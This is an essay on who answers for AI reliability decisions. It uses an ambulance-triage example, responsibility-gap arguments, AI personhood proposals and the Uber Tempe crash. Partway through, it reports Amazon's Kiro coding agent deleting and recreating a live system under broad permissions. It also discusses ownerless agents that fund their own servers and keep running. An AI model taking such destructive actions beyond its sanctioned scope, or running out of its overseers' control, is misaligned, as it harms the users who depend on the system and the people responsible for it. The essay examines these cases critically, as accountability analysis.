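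Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome. If the engineer had refused, the manager might have changed the setting personally, and the man would have died anyway. The engineer's act is still a cause, because it was a necessary part of the set of conditions that actually led to the man's death. The vendor contributed through the software's low estimate but not through its default, which was no longer in use.

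Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position. Porter and colleagues think a role is fair to assign only if it is clear, suited to its purpose, feasible and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The engineer's role may fail this test if the service expects staff to follow instructions without question and also keep callers safe.

Porter and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Nobody could have predicted this man's death, but the manager could have predicted from the manual that more people like him would wait too long, so ignorance is no excuse. The engineer acted voluntarily even though he was following an instruction, but a threat of dismissal would weaken the case for blame. Blame also requires that the person fell short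 of a moral duty. The vendor met its duty to warn, so on these facts it has to answer questions about its software but does not deserve blame for the death.

Porter and colleagues hold that an organisation such as the vendor can bear moral responsibility only in the sense that its members do. They take this view partly for consistency, because if a company could be a moral agent in its own right without a mind, it would be harder to deny that software could be one too.

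Liability is exposure to legal sanctions, including the duty to pay compensation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claim for negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even when the employer is not at fault, so the family would normally sue the ambulance service rather than the engineer.

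The call handler's case shows why the occurrence must be described exactly. Porter and colleagues point out that someone can be responsible for acting on an AI system's diagnosis but not for the threshold at which the system flags a scan. The handler followed the ranking and did not help choose setting B. An inquiry into "the failure to send an ambulance" would begin with the handler, while an inquiry into "the decision to accept 60 more misses" would begin with the manager.

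If the manager had consulted clinicians and concluded that setting B would save lives overall by keeping crews free, perhaps nobody would have acted wrongly. The man would still be dead, and his widow could still reasonably ask why the service had raised the threshold. The manager would have nothing to answer for under the blame-based conception, but under Bovens's definition the manager has to answer either way, and the forum has to find out, among other things, whether anyone is to blame. Bovens's definition is the better starting point for reliability decisions because careful decisions also lead to deaths.

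### Many hands

Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. "Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who caused a harm. They may work in different teams and companies, and their programs depend on other programs. The fault may also lie in the hardware or in how it connects to the software.

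Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a decision. The man's call might have received a low estimate because a contractor had labelled earlier calls about vague chest pain as minor, or because a speech-recognition model from another company misheard him. Cooper and colleagues note that developers often build on a large company's general-purpose models, which many people helped to make. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a review of research on responsible AI, lists modular design, the supply-chain metaphor and people's lack of power to act among the barriers to good practice. Someone who supplies a single component can easily think that any harm is for whoever assembles the system to deal with.

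Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because people often leave before the effects of their choices appear. He says a forum can respond by holding the organisation itself to account, making the person at the top answer for everyone, holding any member answerable for the whole, or judging each person by their own contribution. He thinks the last is the most morally adequate when the forum punishes people, and that holding any member answerable for the whole is rarely fair.

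A forum can combine these approaches. The ambulance service could compensate the widow as an organisation and its director could explain the decision to the council, while an inquiry works out what the manager and the engineer each did. The manager's failure to read the manual is no less serious if a contractor also labelled calls badly. Some philosophers argue that learning systems can cause harm for which nobody meets the conditions of responsibility, which is different from claiming that there are too many candidates. Cooper and colleagues consider it technically challenging but possible to trace a harm through the many components.

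### Bugs and accepted errors

Programmers have long described bugs as a natural hazard of software, as if nobody could be expected to prevent them. Nissenbaum thought this let people avoid answering for faulty work. But as tools improve, failing to prevent a bug can go from excusable to negligent. Now that Claude has written machine-checked proofs for more than a hundred software libraries, a vendor whose program loses an emergency call will find it harder to argue in its defense that all software has bugs.

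Machine learning has strengthened the excuse in another way. A conventional program that gives the wrong answer has a defect that somebody ought to fix, but developers expect a learned model to be wrong some of the time, and they measure how often. They even distrust a perfect score, because it usually means that the model has memorised its training examples. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate in tests. Its developers can avoid admitting to a mistake however well it performs in use. If it proves 94% accurate, they can say of every missed tumour that the system is performing as expected, and if accuracy falls well below 94%, they can call the drop a bug.

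The excuse that an error was expected confuses two meanings of "expected". A doctor expects some patients to miss their appointments, meaning she predicts it, but she also expects them to attend, meaning she has a right to demand it. Testing showed that errors would occur in 6% of cases, but it could not show that this rate was good enough. The person who judged that it was and released the system should answer for that judgment.

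The figure may also hide serious errors. If 6% of patients have skin cancer, a program that labels everyone healthy is 94% accurate but misses every cancer. Whoever accepted the error rate should therefore be able to say which errors it includes and whom they affect.

Developers can rightly reply that some error is unavoidable. Doctors miss tumours too, and if a hospital disciplined somebody for every tumour the system missed, it might give up a tool that does better than its doctors. That is a good defence against blame for a single error, but it doesn't explain why the developers stopped at 94%, why they preferred missed tumours to unnecessary biopsies, or why no doctor looked at the doubtful cases.

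In the ambulance example, setting B misses 100 emergencies. Setting A would also have missed 40 of them, but it would have caught the other 60, including the call about the man with chest pain. To answer his widow honestly, the service would have to say that it accepted those 60 misses to avoid false alarms, and name the person who made that choice.

Developers can also blame chance. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing the order of the training examples led to surprising differences in tumour detectors' performance. Even if the order is random, developers who train only one model and release it without comparing it with others have chosen to do so.

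A deployer can limit the excuse by deciding in advance how much deviation calls for an investigation. At setting B the ambulance service can expect about eight misses a month. Chance alone would very rarely produce 20, so after a month with 20 misses the vendor could no longer say the software was performing as expected.

### Blaming the computer and blaming the user

Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death, but it intended nothing. People are more tempted to blame an AI system because companies describe such systems as intelligent or autonomous. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) attributes the problem to two meanings of "autonomous". A machine can be autonomous because it runs without step-by-step instructions, or a being can be autonomous because it governs itself by principles it has accepted. The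 paper argues that only the second meaning implies moral responsibility and that no current AI system fits it. When an AI agent deletes a live system, people had designed the agent's training, set its permissions and authorised its use.

An interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, in December 2025 led to a dispute over whether the AI or its user was to blame. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026), four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon rejected the account and attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption affected one service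 in one region, that no customers had enquired about it, and that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same thing.

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. But the newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

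Both explanations may be true. Kiro's action and the engineer's excessive permissions could each have been necessary for the failure. Neither explains who allowed an agent to change a live system without a second person's approval. Managers usually make that kind of decision about fallback and permitted conditions. The new rule suggests that the cause wasn't confined to one engineer's mistake, though it doesn't prove that the old arrangement was negligent, since organisations often learn from small accidents. Outsiders can't settle what happened, because the Financial Times relied on anonymous sources and Amazon has an interest in defending its product.

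Cooper and colleagues call the opposite of blaming the computer "the human user as scapegoat", and give the example of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. A company that says a user misused its product may be right, but it may also be hiding unclear instructions or a product name that overstated what the product could do. The ambulance service's vendor could fairly say that the service should never have changed the default, but only because the manual explained what the change would do.

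### Ownership without liability

Software companies claim strong rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for what those products do. Nissenbaum noticed this in the licence agreements of the 1990s, and Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in today's terms of service. Some companies also refuse independent audits on the grounds that their systems are trade secrets. The ambulance vendor might sell its software under a contract that excludes liability for deaths and forbids the service to inspect how the model was trained. The service would then have to explain the model's rankings without that information.

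One remedy is strict liability, which requires a company to compensate people for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues support it for harms with many contributors, because it shifts the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. Courts and legislatures decide where it applies.

But payment can't replace an explanation. If the vendor's insurer paid the widow on condition that she kept silent, the vendor would have met its liability without accounting for anything. A manager who chose setting B carefully might owe nobody money and still have to justify the choice to the council. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay leaves out much of what makes responsibility useful.

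### Why the decision needs a record

A crash or a death usually leaves evidence that something happened, but a reliability decision may leave only a number in a settings file. To question the decision, a forum needs to know who made it and what they knew at the time.

*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) discusses Ariane 5, a European rocket lost shortly after its first launch in 1996 because of a software error. The official inquiry concluded that nobody had fully analysed or understood the relevant design decision, and no individual was held directly responsible. An inquiry can reconstruct the technical causes of a failure years later, but it can't explain the reasons for a design decision if nobody had any when it was made.

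Records are also easy to change. In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting about a series of failures of its retail website, including one that lasted six hours. Rogelberg (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon had described a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that an internal document for the meeting at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" (changes made with the help of generative AI) as a factor, and that someone then deleted the reference. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer's action caused it rather than code written by AI. If so, the deletion may have corrected a mistake. Others could have judged this for themselves if the document had kept the original wording and recorded who changed it and why.

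People may write less, or write only what protects them, if they expect lawyers to read it. Some organizations respond by promising not to punish honest reports in incident reviews. But a record also protects people who decided well. Suppose the manager did consult clinicians, and they agreed that setting B would save more lives by keeping crews free. Without a note from that day, the manager would have to convince the committee from memory, after a death, that these reasons came before the decision.

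## The argument that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does

Even when a complete record shows who made a reliability decision and why, some philosophers argue that nobody may be morally responsible for a resulting harm, if it came from a learning system whose behaviour nobody could control or predict. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. In a passage that Oimann and Tollon quote in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he describes a growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

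1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they could control and foresee it.
2. Nobody can control or foresee what a learning system will do in a particular case.
3. The system itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories let us assign and the responsibility people strongly feel somebody should bear. A storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution leaves no gap, because nobody seriously expects to hold a person responsible for it.

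One of Matthias's examples is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause patients serious financial and emotional harm. The example partly undermines his argument, because even if nobody could have predicted that a particular healthy patient would be told she has cancer, she can still ask who decided that patients should accept more false alarms.

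A better test of the argument is a case in which everyone took care. Suppose the ambulance service chose setting A after consulting clinicians and published its reasons. A woman phones with back pain and nausea, which can be signs of a heart attack. In testing, the software estimated a high probability that similar callers' lives were in danger, but it estimates 0.1% for her. She dies waiting for an ambulance, and nobody can work out why the estimate was so low.

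### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which Da Silva summarises. The last column of the table applies them to the woman's death.

| Gap | What is missing | In the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | The ability to understand and explain one's own conduct or other people's | The call handler cannot tell the family why the call ranked so low |
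| Public accountability | Reasons that the public can obtain | The council asks for the reason and the service has none to give |
| Active responsibility | People's understanding of how their work affects what the technology does | A contractor who labelled past calls never knew that the labels would affect callers |

Da Silva objects that calling all of these problems responsibility gaps invites confusion, because they have different causes and remedies. With a tool that explained the software's estimates, the council might get its answer and still have nobody to blame. Training the contractor would help future callers but wouldn't settle who is answerable for this caller's case. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability, and people can disagree with him about that and still accept that the service owes the family a better explanation.

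### Control and foresight

The first premise is too strong if it requires control at the moment of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure, but is responsible because they knew of the risk and chose to drive. According to Oimann and Tollon, Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a military commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may have no control over a particular harm it causes, but does have control over the risk of such harm.

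The comparison with the driver is a little unfair to the ambulance service. The driver could have taken a bus, but without the software the service would have missed 100 emergencies a year instead of 40. Its managers are more like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation because the patient will probably die without it. If the patient dies anyway, the surgeon has to justify the decision to operate but may not deserve blame. The people who control a risk therefore have to justify it, and whether they are to blame depends on how good their justification is.

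The handbook chapter names the commander and the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious culprits when such systems kill. Blaming the occupant seems wrong for a driverless taxi, since the passenger knows far less about the risk than the company and can do nothing to reduce it.

As for foresight, whether anyone could foresee a miss depends on how one describes it. At setting A, with about 167 life-threatening calls a month, the chance of at least one miss in a month is

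1 − 0.98^167 ≈ 97%,

and over a year a miss is practically certain. Nobody could have known that this woman would be among the 40 callers, but the managers knew that there would be about 40. The handbook chapter adds that the kinds of accident a system can cause are limited and mostly foreseeable. A self-driving car may hit a cyclist, for instance, and people who use such a system without knowing this have failed in their duty to find out.

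Defenders of the gap can reply that being responsible for accepting a small, well-justified risk is much less serious than being responsible for a death, so a mismatch remains. One of Himmelreich's conditions for a gap is that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. If an experienced call handler had heard the woman and reasonably taken her pain for a strained muscle, few people would blame the handler, so there is no gap in blame when software makes the same mistake. The defenders' case is stronger for mistakes that no competent person would make, such as the one that led some of Waymo's cars to drive into closed freeway lanes. A human driver who did that would probably be at fault.

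### Failures that nobody could estimate

Pointing to the failure rate answers Matthias's argument only if somebody knows that rate. Robert Sparrow, who applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, stressed that a machine that learns from experience may come to act more on what it has learned than on its original programming. Its past failure rate would then be a poor guide to how often it will fail. The handbook chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could foresee the consequences.

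If the managers know that they have no reliable estimate of the failure rate and go live anyway, they are knowingly risking callers' lives and are responsible for doing so. The same reasoning covers many of the hardest cases, including agents doing jobs much longer than any in their tests. Someone also has to decide to let a system keep learning after release, and that person can foresee that the old test results will stop applying.

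The managers may instead have a sound estimate, but then something happens that no reasonable person would have considered. Suppose a phone company changes how it filters background noise, and the new filter removes the wheezing of people who can't breathe. The software misses several asthma attacks before anybody notices. If the people running the service had monitored its misses and tested for every problem they could think of, it seems wrong to blame anyone.

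This gap in blame is real, but medicines with unknown side effects produced the same gap long before AI. It is usually short, because once the service discovers the problem with the filter, it can foresee the next such miss and is responsible for preventing it. The gap lasts longer if the software changes every week, because each version may fail in a new way. A company that releases updates faster than anyone can test them therefore shouldn't be able to excuse a failure by saying it was new.

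### Groups as responsible parties

Matthias's conclusion also requires that no organisation be responsible. In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel, and nearly 200 people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual who was seriously enough at fault. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account of the case Da Silva quotes, argues that a company can itself be responsible in such cases. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that several individuals were responsible for the disaster, including a crew member who was asleep while the ferry's doors stood open and designers who had fitted no warning lights.

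Pettit's other well-known example is a committee whose members all oppose what the committee decides. His committee votes on a pay cut, but the example also applies to releasing an AI system. Suppose a panel will approve the ambulance software for use if a majority finds it accurate enough, a majority finds the fallback adequate and a majority finds the monitoring adequate.

| | Accurate enough? | Fallback adequate? | Monitoring adequate? | Should it go live? |
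|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software goes live although every member thinks it shouldn't. If it then causes a death, each can point to a consistent record of opposition. Pettit would say the panel is responsible as a group, because the panel made the decision and no individual member did.

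The individuals in the example may still be responsible, because they agreed to vote on each question separately and any of them could have asked for a final vote on the release. Porter and colleagues, who hold that an organisation is responsible only through its members, could fault them for those choices. The disagreement matters less to the woman's family than to philosophers, because both views allow the family to demand an explanation from the service and give the service a reason to change its procedure.

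### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to too much responsibility rather than too little. He is concerned with answerability, the duty to give one's reasons to the people one has harmed. On his view, people are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

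Kiener borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. He also adapts John Gardner's idea that an unmet reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason to keep the child safe, and since he can no longer do that, he should face the parents, explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, he would wrong them again.

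With AI, many people are in the driver's position. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software speeds a car up when it mistakes a gap in fog for clear weather, and an owner, Dan, who has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The car crashes only because the two combine. Carol and Dan both contributed and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that "responsibility is not to be cut up, like a pie", so neither can reduce what they owe by pointing to the other.

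David Shoemaker denies that a faultless driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. Others may accept Kiener's point but object that Matthias was writing about blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing, and he challenges his opponents to explain why anybody would need more blame once everyone involved has given an honest account. If the accounts reveal that somebody was at fault, blame can follow. Kiener's reply seems right for most of what the woman's family could want, though some families also want punishment, which an explanation won't give them.

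Kiener thinks it is impractical to question every engineer, tester, regulator and user, but arbitrary and unjust to pick only a few. This dilemma is milder than he suggests, because a forum can begin with whoever set the target rate, chose the threshold or approved the release, and then follow the evidence. Kiener also thinks that people can volunteer to answer. For example, the director of the ambulance service could announce before the launch that she will answer personally for every missed emergency, so that singling her out would not be unfair.

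### An older dispute

The debate about responsibility gaps has produced many papers and little agreement. Oimann and Tollon think this is because it repeats an older dispute about what responsibility is. On one view, people are responsible if they have certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, and others should hold them responsible only if they do. The other view, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), takes as basic our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving one another. On this view, to be responsible is to be a fitting target of these reactions.

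Sparrow and Himmelreich both start from capacities, but Sparrow believes in the responsibility gap, while Himmelreich denies it and thinks control over the risk is enough for responsibility. Daniel Tigard also denies the gap, but because he thinks our practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who believes in the gap and also treats practices as basic.

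This is why better data on failure rates won't end the argument, although they may settle what a particular manager could have foreseen. Supporters of putting practices first also have to say when a reaction is fitting, because small children wouldn't become responsible if most people began to blame them as if they were adults. That question may soon matter for AI, because ordinary people already tend to treat AI systems as moral agents, according to research cited in *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026).

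### Whether a gap would be bad

John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a robot's actions but no suitable target exists. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they spare people blame for tragic choices, in which every option seriously wrongs somebody.

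Liver allocation shows why this idea is attractive. A surgeon who had to choose between two dying patients might be troubled by that choice for life, and a computer's ranking spares her from making it. But sparing her doesn't require that nobody be responsible. Somebody decided that the score should count survival over only five years, and can still explain why. The choice has moved from a surgeon at a bedside to a committee, and the committee's time to think and consult patients is a good reason to move it. The committee may deserve no blame for the deaths that any ranking would involve, but if it had also been excused from explaining its decisions, younger patients would have had nobody to complain to about the five-year limit.

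The handbook chapter also questions whether a responsibility gap would always be bad, arguing that a programmer can correct a fault without anybody being punished and that a funeral can affirm the worth of a person who has died. Both points count against the idea that somebody must be blamed for every death. But somebody must have a duty to correct the fault, and a family that has held a funeral may still want to know what went wrong. Organisations that benefit from gaps also have an incentive to create them. A developer who escapes responsibility for failures nobody could foresee has less reason to look for possible failures.

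### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga present the gap as a matter of mathematics. They model a group of people and AI agents as a network, with arrows showing whose output influences whom, and ask whether anyone can divide responsibility for every type of outcome among the members while meeting four conditions:

- Attributability: only members who causally affected the outcome receive a share.
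- Foreseeability: no member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could have predicted the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member receives more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The network must contain a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. The call handlers would be in such a loop if the software learned from their decisions. Suppose they rarely send ambulances to low-ranked calls, and the software treats calls that got no ambulance as minor. It will then rank similar calls even lower, and the handlers will send even fewer ambulances.

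Each AI agent also has a degree of autonomy, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops, and n the number of members in the smallest loop. The theorem is that nobody can meet all four conditions if

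Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The proof considers an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop affect. Attributability rules out a share of responsibility for anyone outside the loop. The paper argues that no member can predict this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each would have to predict what an autonomous agent will do. Foreseeability therefore limits each member's share to at most 1 − Λ, so the n members' shares total at most n(1 − Λ). When Λ exceeds the threshold, this total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

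For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility and all three together at most 90%, which leaves 10% that nobody can bear.

Tibebu and Shemtaga introduce the problem with a hospital whose AI agents move ventilators between patients based on their own predictions, overriding the doctors' rules. A patient dies after a decision that the doctor didn't make and the developer couldn't foresee. The theorem does not apply to the simplified version of this hospital that they model, so on the paper's own account, somebody can be responsible there. The smallest loop containing both people and AI consists of a doctor, a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender, and its Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667. The agent that allocates resources isn't in a loop with people at all, because it exchanges signals only with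 another AI agent.

### What the theorem depends on

The result comes mainly from combining the foreseeability and completeness conditions, which can conflict even without AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. He is plainly responsible for the whole death. Yet under the two conditions his share can't exceed one sixth, because he could predict the death with a probability of only one in six. Since nobody else was involved, the other five sixths of the responsibility belongs to nobody. A rule that limits people's responsibility to the probability of the harm can't be right, particularly for reliability decisions, which often impose small risks on many people.

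The gunman example also casts doubt on the paper's companion claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. The proof of that claim assumes that the members' predictions add up to at least 1, but in this example they add up to less than 1.

The limit of 1 − Λ on what each member can predict is also questionable. The paper derives it from how little the members know about one another's choices, but people can be nearly certain of a result without knowing how it will come about. The ambulance managers, for example, are nearly certain that there will be at least one miss in a year. If the limit doesn't hold for an outcome, the contradiction doesn't follow for that outcome.

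The theorem doesn't apply to joint liability, because joint liability doesn't divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. Where the law holds several people jointly and severally liable for a harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, just as Carol and Dan are each fully answerable in Kiener's example. The law doesn't reduce the claim if one of them could foresee only part of the danger. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that such doctrines offer a precedent for handling cases above the threshold. They also say that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

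If its limit on prediction holds, the theorem shows that one way of dividing responsibility fails in one kind of network. The paper also makes broader claims about real institutions, such as that the EU's AI Act may wrongly assume that developers and deployers can bear responsibility for highly autonomous systems. It supports these with no measurements of real systems, and it acknowledges that its simulations of 3,000 random networks test only the model's internal consistency. It also says that audits and transparency can't remove the impossibility "at a fixed autonomy level". But in the model, transparency lowers autonomy by making an agent's beliefs easier to predict, so it can bring a system back below the threshold.

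The paper usefully advises against small loops in which AI agents adapt to the reactions of the people checking them. In the ambulance service's loop, the handlers and the software could together produce misses that neither would have produced alone. An inquiry would struggle to separate their contributions, but it could still ask who decided to let the software learn from the handlers.

### Could the AI system answer for itself?

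Matthias's remaining premise is that the machine can't be responsible. The handbook chapter agrees, arguing that praise and punishment make sense only for something they can affect, and that they can't affect current AI systems. The chapter doesn't rule out machines one day feeling pain, but it notes that this wouldn't be enough, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold them responsible for knocking over a vase. The same argument would rule out holding a company responsible apart from its members.

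Sarma (2026) gives a different reason in *Agency and Architectural Limits*. She argues that a system can be governed by norms only if it treats some actions as forbidden, however great their benefits, and stops itself before taking one. In her view, language models trained on human feedback can't do this because their training reduces every value to a single score, so that anything can be traded for anything else. The argument doesn't establish this, because training with a single score might still produce a model that refuses certain requests whatever it is offered. Testing is needed to find out how reliably any model does so. Even a model that always refused would own nothing it could use to compensate anyone.

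The law could give an AI system some of the rights and duties of a person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of these that societies can take apart. An AI agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote and without anyone believing it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has done, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies.

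They are most concerned about AI agents without owners. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could go on running for years after its owner dies, and then cause harm. A rule that every agent must have a human owner or guardian would fail here. They think even living owners might escape liability by arguing that they couldn't foresee what the agent did. They therefore suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. They compare this with the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners could give a slave to trade with, which also capped the owner's liability.

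That cap is the problem with using personhood more widely. If the ambulance vendor could register its software as a legal person with $1 million, and the software did $20 million of harm, the families would lose most of what they were owed while the vendor kept its profits. Seizing the software would do little good if the vendor had other copies. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports his view that the people who develop AI agents should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do.

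Leibo and colleagues could accept much of this and still defend personhood for agents whose owners can't be found, where a fund is better than nothing. But an agent ends up without an owner because somebody gave it a bank account and the means to pay for its own servers, and didn't arrange for anyone to switch it off. That was a decision about fallback and withdrawal, and a regulator could require that person to justify it before the agent starts running, while they can still be found.

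## Human oversight: authority, control and misplaced blame

Switching off an AI agent requires both authority and control, which different people may hold. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that binds others, control is the practical ability to change what happens, and accountability means having to answer for the results. Each can exist without the other two, so the person in charge of a system may not have all three.

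US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over an aircraft. Yet *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an Airbus's flight computers normally overrule any input that would take the plane outside safe limits. At those limits the pilot still has authority but not control. A technician at the ambulance software's vendor who can change the threshold overnight without asking anyone controls it, but has no authority to decide what it should be. A retired manager whom the council summons to explain the choice of setting B has to account for that choice despite no longer having authority or control.

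Many safety arrangements depend on a human overseer who is supposed to have all three. Uber relied on such an overseer when it tested self-driving cars in Arizona.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

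| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown, stationary object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | None |
| 2.6 | 45 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object, partly in the path | Plan to steer around it |
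| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle, fully in the path | Emergency recognised, braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | A bicycle, fully in the path | Alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but didn't predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that pedestrians did this, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

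Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

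The delay probably mattered less than it seems. By a rough calculation from these figures, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the quicker build-up of braking force that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 24 mph. Recognising her earlier would have made a much bigger difference. When Uber simulated the crash with software from later that year, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

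The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the crash with a dummy and an ordinary Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on the brakes so that both systems could run together.

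Vasquez was alone because Uber had stopped using a second operator about five months earlier. The second operator had taken notes on a laptop, and a new tablet made this easy enough for one person to do while watching the road. Uber said the change let it run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

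Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

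### Who took the decisions

Several of the choices that led to Herzberg's death were reliability decisions, and most of the people who made them weren't in the car.

| Decision | Who took it | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Leave jaywalkers out of the software's predictions | Uber's self-driving division | The system was still in development |
| Hold back emergency braking for one second | Uber's self-driving division | To limit false alarms |
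| Turn off the factory braking | Uber's self-driving division, with Volvo's help | The two systems interfered with each other |
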